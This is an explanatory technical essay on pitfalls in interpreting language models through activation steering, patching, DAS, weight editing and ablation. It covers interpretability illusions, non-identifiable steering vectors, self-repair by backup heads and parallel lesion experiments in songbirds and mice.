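The network outputs A if at least one unit is positive and B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations, and the mean activation for A minus the mean for B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

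| Activation | Coordinates | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Average of the two As | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |

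Steering changes the answer to A in both cases. In the first case, it works only through u₃, which is inactive for every natural activation. A researcher who traced the effect would find u₃ and might conclude that the network normally uses it to recognise A.

Grant and colleagues then move each steered activation to the nearest point between the two natural A activations, which is their average. The answer returns to B, and they take this to confirm that divergence caused the original effect. This evidence is less convincing than the activity of u₃, because the network never produces the average, just as it never produces the steered activations.

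Divergence can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In one example, a third answer, C, has a score of u₃ + c − 1, where c depends on the context. A's score is u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃, B's score is always 0.25, and A wins ties with B. After steering, the first B activation still gives A when c is small, but it gives C when c exceeds 0.75. Without steering, C can't win unless c exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tested only contexts with a small c would think the intervention was safe.

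To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a term to the loss that DAS minimises:

L = ½‖ĥ − h\*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h\*)

Here ĥ is the activation after the swap, and h\* is the average of natural activations in which the hypothesised variables already have the values the swap should produce. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this term a small weight reduced divergence without lowering the accuracy of the swaps.

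Another version of the loss acts only on the directions DAS had identified as causal. On artificial data with ten classes, training on this loss alone gave a divergence of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and both methods were over 99 per cent accurate. When training used one group of classes and testing used another, the new loss gave higher accuracy, and divergence during training explained 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy on the test group.

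The loss reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reliable way to tell the two apart. The loss also uses an average as its target. In the four-coordinate network, the target for A would be (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network classifies as B.

Researchers can detect the problem by recording which units become active under the perturbation but stay inactive on natural inputs with the same answer. They should also report the divergence next to the natural baseline and repeat the intervention in varied contexts, although they can't test every context. Someone who only wants to steer the model needs just the last check, because a new pathway is acceptable for steering if it works reliably.

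### A pathway that is normally inactive

The unit u₃ became active because steering moved the activation in a way that no input does. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that patching can have a similar effect even though every patched value comes from a real run. Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

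(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The unit h₁ varies with the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. The output does depend on h₂, but h₂ is 0 for every input. The signal normally passes through h₃.

A researcher patches along a unit vector v by replacing h with h + (vᵀ(h′ − h))v, where h′ is the activation from the other run. The table shows the result of patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

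| Patched direction | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last direction combines the two units that have no effect when patched separately. The two runs differ along it because h₁ differs. Patching along this direction also changes h₂, which affects the output. The result is the same as patching h₃, although the network never uses h₂ to carry information about the input.

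Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the task of choosing the right one of two names. Each MLP in this model has 3,072 hidden activations but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden layer don't affect its output. The researchers used DAS to find two directions for whether the correct name comes first or second in the sentence. One was in the layer 8 MLP, which an earlier study had found to contribute little to the task, and the other was in the residual stream just after that layer.

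Makelov and colleagues then split each direction into a part that later components use and a part that they do not. They found no direction in the residual stream that was unused by all later components, so for that location they counted only what the three name mover heads use. The table shows how much each patch reduced the margin between the correct and the wrong name, and how often it made the model predict the wrong name. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model scored the wrong name higher on average.

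| Patch | MLP: margin reduced by | MLP: wrong name chosen | Residual stream: margin reduced by | Residual stream: wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Part that is read | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Part that is ignored | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the residual stream, the learned direction depended little on the ignored part. In the MLP, removing the ignored part eliminated most of the effect, and patching the whole hidden layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which is strong evidence that the patch could succeed without the MLP having learned anything about the task.

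They expect the same problem in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP receives the signal that passes between them, so some direction in its hidden layer varies with that signal. The MLP also writes to the residual stream, so some direction in its hidden layer can change the answer. DAS can combine these two directions even if the network doesn't use that MLP.

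### What remains of the dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, a group that includes the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that these directions are real features of how a network represents information, and that the test for illusions would also rule out directions that everyone accepts.

Their example is h₃ in the three-unit network. It splits into a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a part that does not, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching with only the first part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20 per cent of the original effect remains. By this test, h₃ would count as an illusion.

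However, the 20 per cent figure holds only if the part that is read keeps its length of 0.45. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1 before patching. This restores the effect completely, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would reduce the effect further. The rescaled direction is (0, 2, 1)/√5. The two runs differ by 4/√5 along it, and each unit of movement raises the output by √5, so the output rises by 4, from 1 to 5.

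Rescaling doesn't make the test useful in this network, though, because the output reads only one direction. The misleading combination of h₁ and h₂ therefore has the same rescaled part as h₃ and also passes. Without rescaling, the combination keeps 40 per cent of its effect, twice as much as h₃, so neither version of the test can identify the pathway that the network uses. The test can distinguish between directions in GPT-2's MLP, where the output reads 768 dimensions, but Wu and colleagues are right that a good direction may have a part that doesn't affect the output.

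Wu and colleagues also question whether the MLP direction worked at all. It changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, although the model solves the task about 92 per cent of the time, and they regard this as a failure to find anything relevant. They add that a margin can fall by half without any practical effect, for example when a probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025.

But the average margin on this task was about 3.5, or odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name. Reducing it by 46.7 per cent would lower the odds to about 6 to 1, so the direction influenced the model's preference but did not control its choice. Makelov and colleagues point out that three components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

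Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues changed facts that GPT-2 XL recalls by training a separate direction for each pair of facts and testing it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return one fixed answer, and it may not work for any other fact. The criticism doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which tested the directions on new names, objects and sentence templates.

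Researchers still disagree about what counts as a pathway. Patching the three-unit network along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4, and patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4. We could say that both directions carry the signal but normally cancel, or that neither carries it. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the hidden layer's coordinates makes the misleading direction look like the natural one. They prefer the second description for GPT-2's MLP because exact cancellation in so many MLPs seems unlikely, and because the direction exists even with random weights. They also argue that the boundaries between attention heads and MLPs are meaningful because these components do different kinds of work.

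Their result is therefore still a reason not to infer a mechanism from a successful patch. Wu and colleagues have shown that a direction isn't necessarily spurious even if the network ignores part of it, and that a patch with a small effect on answers is weak evidence of any mechanism.

### A part that does more than the whole

The MLP direction also had a much larger effect than patching the entire hidden layer that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Let Δ be the difference between the two runs' activations and w the gradient of the output. To first order, patching along a direction d of length 1 changes the output by

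(wᵀd)(dᵀΔ)

The effects of patching each direction in a full set of perpendicular directions add up to wᵀΔ, the effect of patching everything. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching everything only if the other directions together move the output the opposite way. In the three-unit network, the directions (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and h₃ contribute 4, −4 and 4, which add up to the correct change of 4.

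The largest effect that any single direction can have is

½(wᵀΔ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖)

and the direction that achieves it lies halfway between w and Δ. Here w is (0, 2, 1) and Δ is (4, 0, 4), so the largest effect is about 8.3. This patch would make the output 9.3, although changing the input itself makes it only 5. An optimiser that looks for the largest effect will choose this direction instead of h₃.

DAS often behaves like such an optimiser. It usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the target answer even after the effect exceeds what the network produces naturally. On a movie-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that a DAS direction in the last activation before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input. Across fourteen models, the excess mostly disappeared when they trained DAS to match the natural effect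 instead.

Published scores on CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, show the same excess, with DAS typically scoring two to three times as high as patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of such excesses to the training objective, so the higher scores may not mean that DAS isolates the relevant concept better. In Makelov and colleagues' successful case, the learned direction in the residual stream reduced the margin by 140.7 per cent, compared with 123.6 per cent for the whole activation. Given Tanyel and Ayvaz's result, the extra 17 points do not strengthen the case for that direction, though other evidence supports it.

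Researchers should therefore patch the whole component whenever they report a learned direction inside it. If patching along the direction works but patching the whole component doesn't, the direction's success is poor evidence that the network uses the component this way. This check misses some cases. In the three-unit network, patching the whole hidden layer gives an output of 5, the same as patching along the misleading direction. Researchers can also remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore, rescale the rest to length 1 and patch again. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream and tracing which components write to the direction and read from it.

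### Many steering vectors with the same effect

A steering vector can change behaviour through entirely normal pathways and still not be the only vector that does so. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never single out one vector. For a small push, steering with αv changes the logits by about αJv, where J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how fast each logit changes with each coordinate of the activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then

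J(v + v₀) = Jv

and the two vectors v and v + v₀ have the same effect. In the network with a copied unit, for example, adding (1, 0) or (1, 5) to the two units gives the same output, because nothing reads the second one. We could replace the 5 with any other number, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent. Claiming that the network represents a concept along (1, 5) would be a mistake, even though steering with it works.

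The algebra is correct, but it assumes that some directions have no effect in later layers on any prompt, and large language models may not have any such directions in the residual stream. The Jacobian J varies with the prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. A language model also has many more logits than activation coordinates, so J need not have any null directions. Makelov and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, every direction in the residual stream after layer 8 could affect at least one later component.

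Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the number of ignored directions from how activations vary across 200 prompts rather than from the Jacobian. Only about 60 of the 4,096 directions in Llama-3.1-8B varied appreciably, and they assumed the rest had no effect on the output. But 200 prompts can't reveal more than 200 directions of variation, so the method would report a large null space for any model of this size. A direction can also affect the output without varying across prompts. In the three-unit network, h₂ never varies, yet changing it has a large effect on the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the null space estimated from activations matches that of the Jacobian.

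The main experiment used mean-difference vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in two models. It added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to each and compared the scores that automatic classifiers gave the text with and without the addition. The measure was Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation, and values below 0.2 counted as negligible. Over ten random vectors per trait, the average was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula for the steering vector does not fix its length, so an addition of length 1 may have been small in comparison.

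Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared each mean difference with the direction along which activations varied most. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the classifier scores of the steered texts differed by at most 0.25 standard deviations. They conclude that geometrically distinct vectors can be equivalent. However, the effect sizes compare steered texts only with each other, so two vectors that hardly changed the trait would also appear equivalent. In a later test with different kinds of prompt, adding a perpendicular vector changed truthfulness and agreeableness by about 0.7 on familiar prompts, which they attribute to noise in the classifiers.

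The logit measurements show that the added directions did have an effect. Across the ten combinations of model and trait, perpendicular vectors of the same length as the steering vector changed the logits by 54 to 105 per cent as much as steering did. The later layers clearly responded to these vectors, although the classifiers often did not detect a difference in the text.

Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that adding a perpendicular vector changed the logits less than replacing the steering vector with a random one, but this follows from geometry. Adding a perpendicular vector of equal length moves the activation by that length, whereas replacing the steering vector with a nearly perpendicular one moves it about √2 times as far. If the change in logits were proportional to the distance moved, the ratio of the first change to the second would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. In Qwen the ratios were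 between 0.67 and 0.73. In Llama they were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68. The steering vector there affected the logits more than the perpendicular vectors did, so replacing it also removed a larger effect.

The broader conclusion doesn't depend on an exact null space. A classifier reduces a text to a single score, and many changes to the logits can give the same score. The SteerCheck audit provides better evidence for this, since directions only loosely related to the steering vector had most of its effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath describe this as a limit on interpretation, not on steering. A vector can be useful even if many others would work as well.

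A researcher who believes a vector represents a concept can test how much of it matters by adding perpendicular vectors of equal length and measuring the logits and the behaviour, with an unsteered run for comparison. If the behaviour stays the same, the researcher has identified a set of directions rather than a single one. To choose among them, they need other evidence, such as which direction varies naturally with the concept and whether removing it weakens the behaviour.

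### Editing a fact where it may not be stored

Editing a model's weights raises the same problem about location. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that adds noise to the subject of a factual prompt. If restoring a layer's original activations brings back the right answer, researchers often conclude that the fact is stored in that layer, which would suggest that edits work best there.

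In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this by comparing tracing effects with the success of edits. In a regression that already included the choice of layer, the tracing results explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variation in success. The relationship was positive when the edited model had to recall the fact from a noisy subject, as in causal tracing, but even then tracing explained only about 3 per cent. Editing five neighbouring layers instead of one did not bring tracing effects and edit success into closer agreement.

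Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation based on inactive pathways. They studied ROME, which changes an MLP's output matrix from W to W + abᵀ. For an MLP activation x, the edit adds (bᵀx)a to the output. The vector b detects the subject of the fact, and a pushes the model towards the new answer. For the edit to work, the MLP's activations must differ between subjects and later layers must respond to a, but the MLP need not have stored the original fact.

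To test the explanation, they approximated ROME edits in GPT-2 XL by changing activations along a single direction. The approximation was close in layers 20 to 35. They scored success as

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output ignores, every score fell below 0.001. This supports their account, but they judged the edits only by the new answer and by the overall disturbance to the MLP's output. They did not check whether related facts changed to match.

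Locating a mechanism can still help to change behaviour, despite the poor match between tracing and editing. It helped Sankaranarayanan and colleagues choose attention heads, but their patches resembled the later steering, whereas causal tracing restores an existing fact and editing inserts a new one. An edit that introduces its own pathway isn't defective for that reason, since its purpose is to change the model.

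Before taking a successful edit as evidence of where a fact is stored, researchers should repeat the edit in layers where tracing finds little effect. If it works as well there, its success doesn't show where the fact is stored.

### Algorithms that fit any network

Interchange interventions are supposed to provide stronger evidence because they test a detailed prediction about what an activation represents. The theory behind them, causal abstraction, concerns whether a simple algorithm and a network respond in corresponding ways to interventions. An alignment map links the algorithm's variables to the network's activations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the usual procedure "what-then-where" because researchers first choose an algorithm and then search for it in the network.

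*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complex. A perfect match then gives no information about how the network works.

Suppose every input to the earlier network that adds three numbers leads to a different activation, so the activation identifies the input. If the network first adds the first two numbers, then replacing that partial sum in 1 + 2 + 3 with the one from 4 + 5 + 6 should give 12. An unrestricted map can produce this answer by inserting the activation for 4 + 5 + 3.

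Another hypothesis is that the network first adds the last two numbers. Under this hypothesis, the swap should give a partial sum of 11 and leave the first number at 1. The map can insert the activation for 1 + 5 + 6, and the network again outputs 12, as predicted. Both hypotheses can pass every such test, whichever order the network uses to add the numbers. The map computes which input would give the required answer and replaces the whole activation with the one for that input, so the test shows only that the network can add.

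Most studies avoid this extreme by allowing only linear maps, which can rotate activations and select directions but can't look up inputs one by one. The usual justification is that networks represent concepts along linear directions. If this is wrong, a linear map may miss a real mechanism, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much more complexity to allow. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They conclude that causal abstraction can still be useful, but that it needs an assumption about how networks encode information.

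The assumption that networks represent variables linearly has held up well so far. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had found a variable with a non-linear representation in a large pretrained language model. It does mention small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear form, so the assumption doesn't hold for every network. The paper also treats the choice of permitted interventions as part of the claim, so a researcher claims that a network implements an algorithm under a stated set of operations on its activations. This makes the claim testable but leaves open which operations are the right ones.

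Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't completely remove the problem either. As Tanyel and Ayvaz note, Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes gave the algorithm's answer more often than the network solved the task, and suggested that the map may have learned part of the task. The misleading direction in the three-unit network was also linear.

Researchers should therefore compare a high score for one algorithm with the scores of rivals that imply different internal steps in the network. They should choose the permitted maps in advance, fit the same kind of map to each algorithm, and test them all on new inputs. They can also repeat the fit on a network with random weights to see how much of the score comes from the map. If the rivals score as well, the swaps may still be a usable way to change the network's answer, but they don't show which algorithm it runs.

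## When a perturbation has no effect because the network compensates

A perturbation can leave behaviour unchanged even when the component it targets matters. The perturbation may have been too small to leave the activation plateau, or a second component may do the same job, as in the OR circuit. Later parts of the network can also change their output when a component is removed and make up for some of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Brains compensate too, and experiments on them show that a sudden perturbation can also make a region look more important than it is.

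### Direct and total effects

An attention head can affect the output in two ways. It has a direct effect because it adds a vector to the residual stream that raises or lowers each token's logit, even if every other component keeps its normal output. The vector also changes the inputs to later components, which changes their outputs. Ablation measures the total effect, which includes both.

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the right token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.5. The rest of the network must have made up 1.5. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect, which here is

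−0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5

The repair can come from several places at once, as in this invented example.

| Contribution to the right token's logit | Intact | Head removed |
|---|---|---|
| The head | 2.0 | 0 |
| A later head that does the same job | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| A neuron that opposes the answer | −0.4 | 0 |
| Everything else | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Sum | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| Logit after normalisation | 11.0 | 10.5 |

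The later head partly replaces the first head's contribution, adding 0.6. The neuron had been suppressing the answer in response to the first head's signal, so it stops firing when that signal disappears, which adds another 0.4.

The remaining 0.5 comes from normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head whose output points the same way as the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the network divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow, here by 5 per cent. This happens even if no other component changes its output.

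The total effect of 0.5 correctly describes what happens when the head is removed. But the head contributes four times as much in the intact network, and if compensation had been complete, ablating the head would have had no effect.

### The first measurements

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured both effects on 1,209 factual prompts in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

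Later layers in Chinchilla compensated for the perturbation. Another attention layer contributed more to the answer, and late MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit lowered it less. For perturbations in the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Earlier work on GPT-2 had suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, which switches off random units during training, but Chinchilla was trained without it.

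Rushing and Nanda moved from whole layers and factual prompts to single heads and ordinary text. They ablated each head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the model's training data and found self-repair, as they did in other model families. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the correct token's logit even rose after the ablation. They roughly estimated that normalisation compensates for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. Much of the remaining repair came from small sets of neurons that had counteracted the ablated head, although the neurons differed between prompts. They doubted that self-repair has a single clear explanation.

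### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The clearest case is indirect object identification, where three name mover heads copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the margin between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads, which an earlier study labelled backup name movers, increase their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

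The backups' contribution could rise without preserving the answer, so Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the backups at their outputs from the intact run. The margin fell by a further 0.57, which shows that the backups' response to the removal helps preserve the answer. The fall was only about half of what the backups had gained, perhaps because later components compensated for the freezing.

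### Switching on, or responding all along

A single ablation compares only two states, so it can't test whether a "backup" component is held in reserve, as the word suggests. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) changed the signal gradually instead. They asked four open models from 2024, one each from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the preference for the right answer.

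They moved the core's activation in steps from its normal value (λ = 1) to its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer (λ = −1). At the midpoint, λ = 0, the core carries no information about the answer. At each step, they measured how much a later component contributed to the margin, and fitted a straight line:

E(λ) = b + γλ

If b is 0.1 and γ is −0.4, the component subtracts 0.3 from the margin in the intact network, adds 0.1 when the core's information is gone, and adds 0.5 when that information is reversed. A component held in reserve would keep its resting value until the core's signal fell below some threshold.

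Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines to three steps and predicted the two steps in between with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Of the 81 later components that the core could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these had a negative slope. The strength of a component's response also correlated with how closely the core's write vector matched the weights through which that component reads the stream. They conclude that self-repair is the release of an opposition that was already there.

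The evidence for a gradual response is good on this task, although Ahmad and colleagues accept that another smooth curve might fit as well. "Release of opposition" is too narrow a description, because a negative slope means only that a component contributes more as the core's signal falls. The backups in GPT-2 small already favoured the right name before the ablation, so their rise from 0.57 to 1.68 is extra support for that name. Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten heads in that circuit and found reliable lines for seven, all with negative slopes, which fits both release of opposition and extra support.

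The 52 also can't show how common such components are, because Ahmad and colleagues chose their candidates by whether the weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth and falsehood, and they studied only one task at one token.

The scale of ablations helps explain why self-repair looks so noisy. The earlier unit has the value 11 for "yes" and 9 for "no". Zero ablation puts it at λ = −10 on a "yes" input, which reverses its signal and makes it ten times as large. On a "no" input, it puts the unit at λ = +10, which makes the signal ten times as large without reversing it. A later component that opposes the unit would help the right answer in the first case and harm it in the second. Mean ablation is close to λ = 0 on average, but can be far from it on inputs where the two values are close together.

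Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the response they examined to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's figure suggests. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because deleting a head tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream, while swapping a neuron's value for another naturally occurring value doesn't necessarily do so.

### A songbird region that the song can do without

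A sudden perturbation can also make a component seem more important than it is, as Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) found in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*. They studied the brain region Nif in zebra finches, whose males sing a learned courtship song. Nif sends excitatory input to HVC, a region thought to generate the song's timing.

The researchers first destroyed Nif permanently in five birds. The birds did not sing for the first day, and when they started again two days after surgery, their songs were much as before. To see what the loss of Nif does in the first hours, the researchers then silenced it on both sides with a drug. The birds still sang, usually within 20 minutes, but their songs were severely degraded and resembled the babbling of young birds. Injections slightly above Nif had no such effect.

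Taken alone, the drug experiment would wrongly suggest that Nif produces the structure of the song, and the lesion experiment would wrongly suggest that Nif has nothing to do with it. To reconcile the two results, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side. HVC's spontaneous activity dropped at once and recovered within hours. Its activity during song returned to the old pattern over the next few days, along with the song. The more of Nif they had destroyed, the more HVC's activity changed. The likely explanation is that HVC can generate the song without Nif but depends on Nif's excitation to keep its neurons active, and needs time to adjust when that input stops.

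The same contrast appeared in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing motor cortex with a drug disrupted the skill, but rats with motor cortex lesions could still perform it when tested days later. One rat went through both procedures with the same results. Relearning can't explain the recovery, because the animals had no chance to practise in between.

Zero ablation can cause a similar error in a transformer by removing a constant that later layers rely on. Mean ablation would have kept that constant.

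### Silencing one side or both

Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, used joint silencing to test how two regions depend on each other. They trained mice to wait before licking left or right. During the delay, neurons in a premotor area on each side of the brain show preparatory activity that predicts the movement. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but soon recovered, whereas after they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay.

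Four simple accounts of the area predict different combinations of results.

| How the activity persists | After silencing one side | After silencing both |
|---|---|---|
| Each side maintains only its own | That side does not recover | No recovery |
| Each side needs the other | Neither side recovers | No recovery |
| Either side can maintain it and restore the other | The silenced side recovers | No recovery |
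| Another region maintains it and restores both | The silenced side recovers | Both recover |

Only the third account fits both results. Silencing one side would have left the third and fourth accounts possible, so a researcher might have concluded that the area wasn't needed. Silencing both sides would have ruled out only the fourth.

In a second example, *Methods matter*, a primer on methods for interfering with brain function, reports that animals soon recover their rapid eye movements after losing either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus, but not after losing both.

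Even when two regions are redundant, other parts of the same system may not be. *Activity map of a cortico-cerebellar loop underlying motor planning* examined parts of the cerebellum that exchange signals with the same premotor area. Briefly disturbing those parts abolished the difference in activity between left and right trials, and the difference did not return during the delay.

### Remedies and their costs

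Joint removal is the most direct test for redundancy, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Testing them all on a single task would take almost half a million ablations, even in this very small model.

Gong and colleagues avoid most of this work by starting with a set of heads they already know are important. They remove each of the other heads once with the known set in place and once without it, and rank the heads by how much larger the effect is without the set. If removing a head changes nothing at first but causes a drop of 1.7 logits once the known set is gone, the head is probably a backup. With three known heads, this takes two evaluations for each of the other 141 heads plus two shared ones, or 284 in total.

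On the name task, their ranking separated the eight documented backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. The AUROC fell to 0.40 when they first removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, so the ranking doesn't merely pick out heads that matter in a damaged model. The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. The ranking agreed with repair measured by freezing in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12. The method also requires a known set of heads to remove first.

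Measuring direct effects takes much less compute because one run is enough. The researcher multiplies each component's output by the matrix that produces the logits. If the direct effect is large and the total effect is small, something later in the network is compensating. But a small direct effect is not evidence that a component is unimportant. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects and almost no direct ones, because they act through the layers that follow.

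A researcher can also block the compensation. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the normalisation factor, avoiding zero ablation, or using path patching, which changes only what a component sends along chosen routes. Freezing lets a researcher attribute the repair to particular components, but it combines activations from two runs, which the network may never do by itself. Path patching requires choosing among the connections between components, which far outnumber the components themselves.

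Recording downstream activity is easy in a neural network, where every activation is available, but difficult in animals. Otchy and colleagues operated on 11 birds for their recordings, and the lesion was large enough in only four.

Short and lasting perturbations are harder to compare in neural networks. If the weights are fixed, all compensation takes place within a single run, so the network does not adapt even if the ablation is repeated a thousand times. The closest equivalent to a lasting perturbation is to keep the component switched off during further training. This takes far more compute, and the network may relearn the task in another way. Otchy and colleagues could prevent such relearning by withholding practice.

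It is also not obvious how long to wait after a perturbation. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes songbirds whose songs remained disrupted for 30 to 90 days after researchers permanently muted many inhibitory neurons in HVC. The songs eventually recovered, but some of HVC's activity was still abnormal, so recovered behaviour doesn't show that the mechanism has returned to its earlier state.

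### From a component's role to the organisation of a mechanism

Hu and colleagues use the finch and mouse experiments to argue for five principles of inference. The first is to treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis. The second is to distinguish information that is present from information the system uses. The third and fourth deal with the problems in these experiments. The fifth is to check which parts of an explanation hold across conditions and then reconsider the original choice of unit.

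The third principle separates causal relevance from causal role. An ablation can show that the output depends on a component, but the result also depends on how the rest of the network responds. Hu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which operation the component performs and to predict where and when a perturbation should have effects, and which quantities should stay the same. If Nif stored the song, destroying it should ruin the song permanently. If Nif only keeps HVC active, HVC's activity should fall at first and then recover along with the song, which is what happened.

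The fourth principle separates the roles of components from their organisation, which is how those roles depend on one another. The mouse experiment shows that we can study organisation by listing the possible dependencies, then choosing perturbations that give different results under each.

This advice is easiest to follow when there are few possibilities. The mouse study involved two hemispheres and a handful of accounts, whereas a language model has hundreds or thousands of heads, and the principles give no rule for choosing which ones to perturb together or when to stop. They are more useful for deciding how much a result supports. Removing three name movers from GPT-2 small causes only a small drop in performance, which supports only the claim that the model can do the task without them. Evidence that these heads attend to the right name and copy it supports a claim about their role.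 The claim that eight other heads can take over is about how the network is organised, and supporting it required the joint removal and the freezing test.

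## From an average effect to reliable control

An average effect hides how much a perturbation's effect varies between inputs. Rushing and Nanda found that the amount of self-repair varied widely from one token to the next, so a perturbation of fixed strength can have a large effect on one input and almost none on another. It can also have the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs.

Suppose steering raises the margin for the wanted answer by 0.5 on 60 per cent of inputs and lowers it by 0.5 on the other 40 per cent. The average change is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.1, the same as for a vector that raises the margin by 0.1 on every input. More data would only make the estimate of this average more precise. With 1,000 inputs, its standard error is about 0.015, so the average effect is clearly above zero, but steering still lowers the margin on 400 of those inputs.

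The average margin can rise even while the answers get worse. Suppose the margin starts at −2 on the 60 per cent of inputs where steering raises it, and at +0.3 on the 40 per cent where steering lowers it. Before steering, the model gives the wanted answer on 40 per cent of inputs. After steering, the margins are −1.5 and −0.2, so it never gives the wanted answer.

### How steering varies between inputs

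Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured this variation on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's attitudes and personality. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat with mean differences at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times the vector. For each question, they fitted a straight line to the margin across these strengths and used its slope to measure how well steering worked. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, which means that steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

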